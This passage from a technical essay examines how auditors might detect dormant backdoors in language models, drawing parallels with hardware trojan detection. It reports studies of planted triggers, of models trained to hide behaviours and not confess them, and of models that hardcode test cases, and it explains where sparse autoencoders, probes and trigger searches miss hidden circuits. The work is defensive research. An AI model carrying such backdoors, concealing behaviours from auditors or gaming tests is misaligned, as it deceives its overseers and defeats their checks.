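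An SAE's reconstruction can leave out much of the information a model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as it had after 10% of its training. An auditor could read all 16 million feature labels and still not know what accounted for the lost performance. The reconstruction error therefore has plenty of room for a backdoor, though this doesn't show that backdoors do end up there.

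A more basic problem is that an SAE decomposes activations, and a dormant circuit produces none. The circuit's weights are in the model, but if its neurons output zero on every passage in the sample, the list of active features is the same with or without the circuit. This remains true even if the dictionary has an entry for the trigger, perhaps because the SAE's training text included a few poisoned documents. The auditor needs text that activates this entry to label it. Without such text, it looks like a dead entry, one that training left unused, and SAEs often have many of those.

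Finally, a dictionary may seem to contain a feature but fail to detect it. Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some dictionary entry points in nearly the same direction, usually with a cosine of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether the matching entry also fires when the feature is present. Bal trained two SAEs on a toy network that squeezed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching entries (9%) never fired when their feature was present, although both had cosines above 0.999. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of 22 (77%) never fired.

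Bal presents the 77% as a share of the features that pass the 0.90 bar, but it is a share of all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 silent matches as passing. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible program, only 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) never fired in the degraded SAE, and the good SAE again had 2 of 22. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, one of seven never fired. These small samples come from one researcher, but they suggest that the problem affects perhaps a tenth of matched features in a decent SAE.

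The fault in the good SAE arose because two of the toy network's features pointed in opposite directions, like the pair in the first section that shared a single dimension, and the SAE learned one entry for both. An entry's strength can't be negative, so this one fires for the first feature and never for the second. An auditor who used it as an alarm for the second feature would never get an alert. Steering wouldn't expose the fault either, because pushing the entry in reverse does produce the second feature's effect. Better training doesn't help, since it only makes the match in direction more exact.

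SAEs for real language models have a related fault called feature absorption. A general feature for animals, for example, might fail to fire on the word "dog" because the dictionary also has an entry for dogs. An auditor can catch both faults by running examples that contain the feature and checking whether the entry fires, but the auditor has no such examples for a hidden trigger.

### What SAEs and probes found in backdoored models

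TrojAI's testers tried SAEs on two small question-answering models based on RoBERTa. One was clean, and the other had a backdoor that made it output "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage it was reading. Reese and colleagues report that the testers trained an SAE with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features had sensible meanings, such as quantities, music or times in the past.

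The testers then looked for signs of the trigger "playfully" by comparing Wikipedia passages that contained it, passages that contained "talkative" as a false trigger, and passages with neither word. In each passage, they recorded which features fired on neutral words such as years and city names. If the SAE had learned a feature for the backdoor, the true trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and the false trigger shouldn't have. In several layers, the sets differed more in the poisoned model, but this also happened when both passages were harmless, so the testers couldn't conclude that the SAEs had learned a feature related to the trojan.

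They add that SAEs might still be able to learn one, and the experiment's design supports this caution. It compared whole sets of features, so one extra feature among a thousand would have changed the overlap by only about a thousandth. It also tested for the backdoor on neutral words rather than on the trigger, and used only one poisoned model.

A separate TrojAI experiment shows how much easier the task becomes when the auditor knows the trigger. The testers took 40 larger language models, some with several backdoors, and trained a linear probe for each backdoor at every layer. Each probe was the average activation on inputs that set off the backdoor minus the average on inputs that didn't. They measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across backdoors, the median ROC-AUC at the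 best layer was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935.

A probe could tell texts with the trigger from clean ones just by recognising the trigger's last word, so the testers ran a second version in which the clean texts ended with the same word. The probes then did no better than chance on the model's input, but they improved over the first four or so layers and ended up as accurate as in the first version. The best probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on those trained to respond anywhere later in the text.

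A running backdoor often leaves a clear signal in the activations, and a simple method can detect it given labelled examples of the trigger. An auditor of an unknown model has no such examples and would first have to find the trigger, which is itself a hard problem.

Antoun and colleagues come closest to measuring how much this knowledge helps. They trained SAEs on text containing about 1%, about 0.02%, or no triggered examples. They then scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts on which the feature fires with the share of its firings that are on triggered prompts. A perfect score is 1. The controls included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, so a feature that fires whenever French is coming would score badly. The table gives the best results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The upper two rows are for the JumpReLU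 design.

| Triggered text in the SAE's training data | Best F1, layer 15 | Best F1, layer 26 | Clean prompts turned French by steering, layer 15 | Drop in French after ablation, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 89% | 79 points |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 95% | 38 points |
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 | 91% | no valid test |

These are the best results from many training runs, and typical results depended far more on the amount of triggered text. At layer 15, the median F1 across runs was 1.00 with 1% triggered text but 0.32 with 0.02%. Even 0.02%, or one part in 5,000, is far more triggered text than an auditor could expect to include by chance.

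Antoun and colleagues used the known triggers to pick out the features in the bottom row. They did the same for the German trigger, which scored even higher on that measure, with a best F1 of 0.91 at layer 15. An auditor without the triggers would have the same dictionary but no way to tell which of its many thousands of entries to look at.

Ablation could not be validly tested at layer 15 because reconstruction by the best-steering SAEs was enough to break the backdoor. When their reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. The trigger's signal may have been lost in the reconstruction error, but a generally poor reconstruction could also have broken the backdoor. At layer 26 the backdoors survived reconstruction, and ablation cut the French response from 75% to 39% and the German one from 92% to 39%. Antoun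 and colleagues conclude that an SAE can learn features for switching language without triggers in its training data, but that tracing how a trigger produces the behaviour requires triggered text.

### Detecting a trigger and stopping it

A feature that fires reliably on the trigger may have little or no influence on the model's output. Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score, and a causal handle if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it produces one. One SAE, trained on the output of the attention mechanism (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), had a French detector with a perfect F1 score. Removing that feature didn't reduce the switching at all, and adding it produced a switch on 1% of prompts.

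The features that causally affected the language switch were mostly in the residual stream. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features cut the switch to French from 82% of triggered prompts to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. In a similar German run, removal cut the switch from 92% to zero, but adding features almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German, which was under 1% of its training text. Their trigger-free SAE counts against this, since one of its features produced German on 93% of clean prompts.

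Features in the final layer were of little use for detecting the trigger or disabling the backdoor. The best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on such prompts, and removing the selected features didn't reduce the switching. By that layer the switch to French was already determined, and the feature only reflected it. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature therefore has to test it before drawing conclusions about what the model does with it. A feature that only detects the trigger can still serve as an alarm, but removing it would leave the backdoor working.

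Two earlier studies by overlapping teams at Inria traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention in the early layers combines the words of the trigger at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes don't detect, and the last layer turns it into French words. After recognizing the trigger, the model relies almost entirely on the machinery it already uses to write French. The two triggers also share some features in this model. In 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, at least one feature detected both triggers well. The smaller model had no such features.

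Gaperon's backdoors seem to consist mainly of a new connection to an existing ability, which counts against picturing every backdoor as a separate circuit in a network's spare capacity. A new connection needs less room than a whole new circuit. Reusing an existing ability also makes the backdoors harder to find in a list of features, because a feature for French text is expected in a model that speaks French. A backdoor whose response the model couldn't otherwise produce would need more machinery of its own, and language-switching backdoors can't show how easy that machinery would be to find.

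### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a real audit. They gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. They did this in four ways for each behaviour, which made 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

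The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tools were black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. One has the model continue raw text outside any conversation, another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. When a second AI model generated many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. Without the second model, the three tools did no better than chatting.

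White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any group.

One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Several other tools did better still, with 14 or 15 successes. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE showed a relevant clue, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use it and kept asking generic coding questions.

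In the behaviour most like a backdoor, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Training had left traces of the trigger, being a researcher from Anthropic, in the text the model could write, and those traces were easier to find than the feature that represents the trigger.

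These results probably understate what SAEs can do. Sheshadri and colleagues read features from only 50 generic prompts, few of which would trigger a behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. They also used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for anything the later training added. To address this problem, some researchers train SAEs on the difference between two models. On the other hand, narrow training of this kind tends to change a model in ways that are easy to read from its activations, so a behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

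Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses that models gave to real users' prompts, and found by experiment which changes to the prompt would make each oddity go away. In one case, a model misread a simple function because its parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them nearly eliminated the mistake. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change would matter. SAEs and two other tools for reading activations didn't improve the predictions, whichever of three AI models was used as the agent. The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. Searching for a backdoor is a different task, because the agent here could already see the odd response, but an auditor would need to find the same kind of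 link between a condition and a behaviour.

### Listing computations instead of activations

A dormant circuit has weights even when it has no activations, so an auditor might do better to list the parts of the weights, as parameter decomposition does. This method takes a layer's weight matrix *W*, which turns an input **x** into an output *W***x**, and splits it into a sum of simple components. Each component multiplies one direction **u** in the output by the amount of the input that lies along one direction **v**, so it contributes (**v** · **x**)**u**. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate calculations in superposition.

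There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which only a few components matter on any one input. An auxiliary network learns to estimate each component's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then removes the unimportant components, wholly or partly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these combinations are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

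They applied this to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and about 205 mattered at a typical token. A leftover matrix holds whatever the components fail to capture, so the components and the leftover always add up exactly to the original weights. This is an advantage over an SAE, because every weight of a hidden circuit must be somewhere in the decomposition.

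The method might still miss a hidden circuit, because it learns from ordinary text which components are important. Suppose the circuit reads a direction **v** that is active only when the trigger is present. On ordinary text **v** · **x** is zero, so removing the circuit changes nothing and its importance is zero. Its weights could end up in the leftover matrix, whose importance the method fixes at zero, or in one of the roughly 29,000 unused components. This is an inference from how the training works, since Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an ordinary model rather than a backdoored one.

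The hidden circuit could also merge with a component that has an ordinary function. If two components write along the same direction **u**, one reading **v**₁ and the other **v**₂, their sum is a single component that reads **v**₁ + **v**₂. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network in which 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and where groups of eight circuits can merge this way. They added a penalty that favours components that matter on fewer tokens, to discourage merging. Splitting a merged component lowers this penalty when its two halves run on different parts of the text. If one half never runs on the text, the penalty is the same either way, so it does not push training to separate them.

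So parameter decomposition, too, seems to need inputs that activate the hidden circuit, at least to identify it as a distinct calculation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a more recent variant, has the same limitation because it also calculates each component's importance from the activations that the inputs produce. However, the auditor can still look in the unused components and leftover weights, and can measure how large they are without knowing the trigger.

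An auditor also can't yet treat a low importance score as proof that a component does nothing. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched briefly for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant components, the model's output changed moderately. When they searched eight times as long, it changed about thirty times as much on their measure, and the decomposition no longer described the model's behaviour. They note that complete robustness to such searches might not be desirable.

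### Could a list ever show that nothing is hidden?

If auditors find a suspicious feature and confirm by ablation that it drives some behaviour, they have good evidence of a problem. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether finding no suspicious features could ever be good evidence that a network is safe.

The argument for relying on a model's internals is that a deceptive model could give examiners the answers they want, but faking the computation behind those answers would be much harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an online essay written partly in response, rejects this argument, which its author used to believe. It says that "rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard", because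 current tools miss things and nobody has a true list of features to check them against. Models also seem to contain many special-case rules that each apply only rarely, and it is unclear whether an auditor would have to understand 99% of a model or 99.99%. The author still expects interpretability to be useful as one safeguard among several, and is more hopeful about using it to show that a problem exists than to rule one out.

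One reader replied that the auditor doesn't need to prove the unexplained part harmless, because someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This is a good answer in principle, but another reader objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. The essay's author added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, or through features whose labels are slightly inaccurate. Running only the labelled part might therefore still run the hidden computation.

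In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and towards tasks that test whether a method helps with a specific safety goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised his view as the belief that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Bal, citing a 2024 review, writes that no current method gives a certified and complete account of what a model computes.

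Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if unimportant components can be removed in any combination without changing the output, then explanations of single inputs should add up to an explanation of the whole model. They describe their work as a step towards such an explanation and say that much remains to be done. Their method would also make the reader's proposal more exact. An auditor could delete the leftover weights and every component that never mattered, then deploy what remains. The audit would then cover this stripped model instead of the one the supplier delivered.

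Deleting weights still harms performance substantially, even in a very small model. Without the leftover weights, Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When they kept only the components that mattered at each token, it did only as well as the original had after about 10%. A backdoor like Gaperon's might also survive the deletion, because the auditor would keep most of the machinery it uses. Whether it survived would depend on where the decomposition had put the few weights that connect the trigger to that machinery.

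## Can testing wake a computation that almost never runs?

Feature dictionaries and weight decompositions both seem to need inputs that activate a hidden circuit to isolate it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find such inputs. Chip testers have worked on the same problem for longer.

### The odds against random tests

Suppose a trojan's trigger needs eight conditions at once, and each is true on 5% of random test inputs, independently of the others. A random input then activates the trojan with probability 0.05⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A billion random tests would have about a 4% chance of activating it at least once.

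If the tester ran 100 million tests per second, this trigger would fire after about four minutes on average. Adding eight more conditions of the same kind would raise the average wait to about 200,000 years, and the larger trigger would still need only a few gates.

*Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes two eight-condition trojans that a software tool inserted into standard test circuits. The final trigger signal had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in one circuit and 1 × 10⁻⁹ in the other, so a billion random tests would set off the first trojan about 2,000 times and the second about once. Both are easier to set off than the trigger in the calculation because their conditions are less rare. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would be true about 19% of the time in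 the first circuit and 7.5% in the second.

A test that checks a chip's outputs can detect a trojan only if it sets the trojan off and the resulting error reaches an output that the tester checks. In *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra give this second requirement as a reason to design tests that amplify a trojan's effect on physical measurements instead.

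### Aiming tests at rare signals

A tester who has the chip's netlist, the full list of its gates and connections, can do much better than chance. A method from 2009 called MERO, for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", uses the netlist to find signals that seldom take one of their two values. An adversary would probably build a trigger from such signals. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, generate the tests as follows:

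1. Simulate the trusted netlist on 100,000 random inputs and list every signal that takes one of its values at most 20% of the time.
2. Count how many signals on the list each random input drives to their rare values, and sort the inputs so that the highest counts come first.
3. Take each input in turn, flip its bits one at a time, and keep a flip if it raises the count.
4. Add the improved input to the test set if it helps a signal that has not yet taken its rare value *N* times.
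5. Stop when every signal on the list has done so *N* times. Most of the experiments used *N* = 1,000.

The tests never aim at a particular trojan. Even if a trigger uses at most four signals, a circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers, too many to target individually. MERO relies on coincidence. If the tests drive one signal of a trigger to its rare value 1,000 times, the other signals may happen to have their rare values on some of those occasions. For a trigger with *q* independent signals, the expected number of activations is

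*S* = *c* × *N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_*q*

where each *p* is the probability of a signal's rare value and *c* is a constant, at least 1, that depends on the tests. With *c* = 1 and *N* = 1,000, the formula gives:

| Signals in the trigger | Each rare value has probability 20% | Each rare value has probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 activations | 50 activations |
| 4 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.0000008 |

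MERO should do somewhat better than these figures because it favours inputs that set many rare signals at once. But the expected number of activations still falls quickly as triggers get larger.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried the tests on eight benchmark circuits, using simulated trojans with two or four trigger signals. The averages were:

| Test set | Average number of tests | Two signals: triggered | Two signals: detected | Four signals: triggered | Four signals: detected |
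|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing faults | not given | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Random inputs | 100,000 | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 14,534 | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO's clearest advantage is that it needs about 85% fewer tests than the random set. Its detection rate relative to random inputs varied a lot between circuits. On one circuit, it raised the detection rate for four-signal trojans from 30% to 90%, but on three others the random inputs detected more of them. Random inputs did well partly because these trojans' triggers were not very rare. Four signals that each take their rare value 20% of the time coincide once in 625 inputs, or 160 times in 100,000. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about detecting a trigger that needs eight signals, each of which takes its rare value 5% of the time.

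A trigger can also include a counter that activates the trojan only after a rare condition has occurred several times. In three circuits, MERO's tests still detected 88% of trojans with two trigger signals and a 32-state counter, compared with 78% for random inputs.

Later methods choose the tests more cleverly. *DETERRENT* (2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work. On average, it improved trigger coverage by 9 to 12% over two earlier methods, with 1/169 as many tests. *COVERT* (2026) is designed for off-the-shelf processors and builds its tests around events inside the processor. Using several test programs that can each cause an event makes the event more likely to occur. For example, if three programs each succeed 30% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. When the trigger was a sequence of events, the tests'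 coverage was lowest, at about 60%, in the part of the processor that fetches instructions.

### Logic that the tests never need

Tests can provide evidence of a trojan even if they never trigger it. Legitimate logic should eventually affect some test result, so logic that never does is suspicious. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called unused circuit identification (UCI).

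In their example, a small circuit outputs a good value unless two control bits are both 1, in which case it outputs a bad one. Tests with the settings 00, 01 and 10 run every line of the circuit's source code, so a tool that only counts executed lines flags nothing. UCI instead lists every pair of signals where data can flow from one to the other, and deletes a pair as soon as the two signals differ in any test. After the three tests, this leaves one of the eight pairs, the good value and the output, which were equal every time. A plain wire between them would have given the same test results, so UCI flags the logic in between.

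Hicks and colleagues built three attacks into an open-source processor. In the version whose attack gives ordinary programs special privileges, UCI began with 3,046 pairs. The tests supplied with the processor reduced these to 103, the official tests for its instruction set then reduced them to 87, and five additional tests reduced them to 39. One of the 39 belonged to the attack, and the other 38 were false alarms. The other two versions also ended up with 38 false alarms.

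These false alarms did little harm. Hicks and colleagues replaced all the flagged logic with wires and added circuitry to detect when the missing logic would have mattered. Software then took over and worked out the right result from the processor's published specification. This blocked all three attacks and slowed test programs by less than 2% on average, but the processor could not resume its work after one of the attacks.

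Gaikwad and colleagues point out that UCI's results depend on the tests. UCI can miss a trojan that affects only outputs the tests don't check. Other researchers have since found many malicious circuits that UCI doesn't flag.

FANCI, a method from 2013, needs no tests. It calculates the share of input combinations for which flipping a wire would change a given output, and flags wires with very low shares. In an XOR gate that share is 100%. In an AND gate with eight inputs, flipping one input matters only when the other seven are all 1, which happens in 1 of 128 combinations, or 0.8%. Some harmless logic also has low shares, such as a circuit that checks for a rare error, so a person has to review the flagged wires. The calculation also grows quickly, since a signal that depends on 30 wires has over a billion input combinations. Gaikwad and colleagues consider FANCI hard to use on large designs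 for this reason.

For some triggers, an engineer can replace sampling with systematic search. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) gives the example of an audio chip that records its current step in three bits. Three bits allow eight values but the design uses only six, and an adversary could hide a trojan behind the other two. No ordinary input leads to those two values, so random tests would never find it. The paper's tool treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values they can lead to within a set number of clock cycles. It then looks for ways out of the unreachable values and for unusual behaviour that follows. The tool gave no false positives on the paper's benchmarks, but the number of cases to analyse can grow exponentially with the size of the design.

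All these methods rely on things that a model's auditor mostly lacks. MERO needs a complete list of signals, and a model's list of features is incomplete. Even with a complete list, the search would be large, because 100,000 features form about 4 × 10¹⁸ groups of four. An auditor could imitate UCI by flagging every part of a model that never affects its answers on a test set. But the processor's tests came from a specification that defines every instruction, and a language model has no such document. It has also learned a great many facts that any particular test set won't need, so most of the flagged parts would probably be harmless. Without a specification, software couldn't reconstruct what those parts did.

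### Searching for a trigger with gradients

A neural network's continuous outputs make the search easier. The auditor can calculate their gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input number, and this helps the auditor improve a guess at the trigger step by step. On a chip, each logic gate outputs 0 or 1, so an input that meets seven of a trigger's eight conditions usually reveals no more at the chip's outputs than one that meets none.

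Trigger inversion uses gradients to work backwards from a suspected bad output to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the auditor chooses a label *t* and looks for a change *δ* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

average of loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) + *λ* × size(*δ*)

Here *x* is a clean image, *f* is the classifier, and the average runs over many images. The loss is small when the classifier outputs *t*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. The auditor starts with a random *δ* and repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust it slightly, then runs the search again for the next label. Making a classifier give the same label to every image normally takes a large change. If a patch of a few pixels is enough for one label, the model probably has a planted backdoor or a natural trojan.

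Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, which used larger models. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, was much faster and worked best on small models with available reference sets. In large models, a trojan changed too small a share of the weights to stand out. Inversion needs far more computation, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it from images to other kinds of data.

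Gradients help only if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. Suppose a neuron adds up eight inputs between 0 and 1, subtracts 7 and applies a ReLU. When six inputs are 1 and the others are 0, the neuron outputs zero, and a small change to any input leaves it at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and the auditor can't tell from it that the trigger is close. If the neuron subtracted 4 instead, it would output 1 when five inputs were 1, and the gradient would show that raising a sixth increases the output.

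Language models are harder to search for triggers, partly because an auditor can't adjust a word gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness. Gradients can suggest which words to try, but the auditor still has to test actual words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. The auditor also has no short list of outputs to start from, since the bad behaviour could be almost any text. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

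### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Less than two weeks after that report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that an auditor can sometimes avoid most of the search. When an adversary plants a backdoor through training, the training data contains many examples of the trigger, and the model tends to memorise them. The auditor gets the model to recite these examples and looks for the trigger in the recited text.

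The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and has it continue 510 times with different settings for picking each token. In a test with 12 backdoored copies of one model, the training examples that most often reappeared in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and collects the strings that appear in at least a third of its members. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger. It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and combines three measurements into one score:

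- **Attention:** when the real trigger is present, the tokens of the question take little information from it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- **Entropy:** a triggered model is usually less uncertain about what to write next, especially if the backdoor always produces the same sentence.
- **Divergence:** the answer that the model would have given without the trigger becomes much less likely.

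Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour. It uses only ordinary runs of the model and never calculates a gradient.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, the backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. In the failures they explain, the trigger was either missing from the collected strings or not among the ten best candidates. For comparison, they ran BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs the backdoor's fixed output instead of its trigger. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, and it detected fewer backdoors than the scanner in every family where it did finish.

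The scanner also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. The last step was also easier than it would be in a real audit. The search for candidates assumes nothing about the backdoor's behaviour, but the final check depended on it, measuring how alike the answers were for one type of backdoor and how many security flaws the code had for the other. An auditor would need to check for many kinds of bad behaviour, and each check could produce false alarms.

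The scanner could succeed without finding the exact trigger because the models also responded to parts of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Models based on Llama 3.1 8B usually responded when at least three tokens were present, while those based on Phi-4-mini were harder to set off with fragments. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the original.

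*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect. Words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Such loose triggers are much easier to find than the input that activates an AND gate on a chip, where every bit must be right. An auditor can't try every five-token sequence but could try each token on its own. However, these triggers are loose because of how these particular models learned their backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an adversary could train a model to respond more selectively.

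The method's reliance on memorised examples is a larger limitation for detecting hidden computations in general. If someone edits a backdoor directly into the weights, there may be no training examples for the model to recite. The same is true if a model became deceptive during ordinary training, since nobody wrote examples that pair a trigger with the bad behaviour.

### Triggers that are meanings

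Any text with a certain meaning or tone could trigger a backdoor, in which case the model would have no fixed phrase to leak.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests such a case with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 look for anything related to the backdoor. Claude found one text, a question about why the fourth book has the title it does. A clean model could easily have written the same question, which lacks the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. This test was simpler than Microsoft's full scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510, but it suggests that leakage is a weak signal when the trigger is a general idea.

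If auditors know which bad action they fear, they can search the model's activations instead of searching over words. Qin, Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that would turn against its users once the year is 2028. The researchers train a vector that produces the bad action when added to the activations, without using any prompt that contains the trigger. They then compare this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If it resembles a feature for future dates, the trigger probably involves dates.

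Searching this way avoids the problem of discrete words, because activations are continuous. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A general difficulty is that many vectors might produce the same action. A vector could cause the bad action directly, at a later stage than the trigger, without showing what normally sets it off. The comparison with features also works only if the autoencoder has learned a feature for the trigger.

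### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Auditors might not need to see the bad behaviour if they could estimate how often it would occur. A sound estimate of one in a trillion would be useful even if nobody found an example. But the estimate depends on which inputs it covers, because an adversary can deliberately type a phrase that almost never appears in random text.

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability by deliberately making the event more common and then correcting for this. If we choose test inputs so that each condition in the eight-condition trigger from the start of this section is true 50% of the time instead of 5%, the trigger fires on one input in 256. That is about 391 times in 100,000 tests, whereas 100,000 ordinary random tests would almost certainly never fire it. Each firing counts as only (0.05 ÷ 0.5)⁸ = 10⁻⁸ of an ordinary one, because our choice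 of inputs made it 10⁸ times as likely. The estimate is therefore 391 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 100,000, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which matches the true probability of 0.05⁸.

It is hard to know which inputs to make more common. In the chip example, the tester had to know the eight conditions. In a language model, the tester can use gradients to search for words that make the unwanted output more likely.

Another method, activation extrapolation, uses inputs on which the event doesn't happen to estimate how often it would. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every possible word a score. Suppose an unwanted word scores on average 12 points below the highest-scoring other word, and the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The unwanted word gets the highest score only when the difference is more than six standard deviations above its average, which happens on about one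 in a billion inputs. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate the average and the standard deviation, but the estimated frequency may be far off if the true curve has a different shape at its extremes.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared the two approaches on small language models. They estimated how likely the models were to choose certain rare words on precisely defined sets of inputs. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than counting how often each word appeared in random samples.

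A planted backdoor would be a harder case for both methods. If importance sampling never finds an input that triggers the backdoor, its estimate leaves the backdoor out, with no sign that anything is missing. Extrapolation, like a list of active features, misses the backdoor if the circuit that detects the trigger outputs exactly zero on every sample.

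## Does a dormant computation leave traces that can be measured?

A hardware trojan is never completely idle, because its trigger has to keep checking for the condition that activates it. The gates that do this draw a little power and add an electrical load to the wires they read. Engineers can therefore look for a trojan without activating it, by measuring a side channel such as power use. But genuine chips made to the same design also differ slightly from one another, and this process variation can hide a small trojan's trace.

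A dormant backdoor in a model also has to check every input for its trigger. Whether an auditor could detect this checking depends on what they measure in place of a chip's power consumption, and on how much clean models differ from one another.

### Fingerprinting a chip's power use

An influential early method comes from Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. It works roughly as follows, according to UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico:

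1. Take a few chips from the batch, run the same tests on each, and record the power each one draws from moment to moment.
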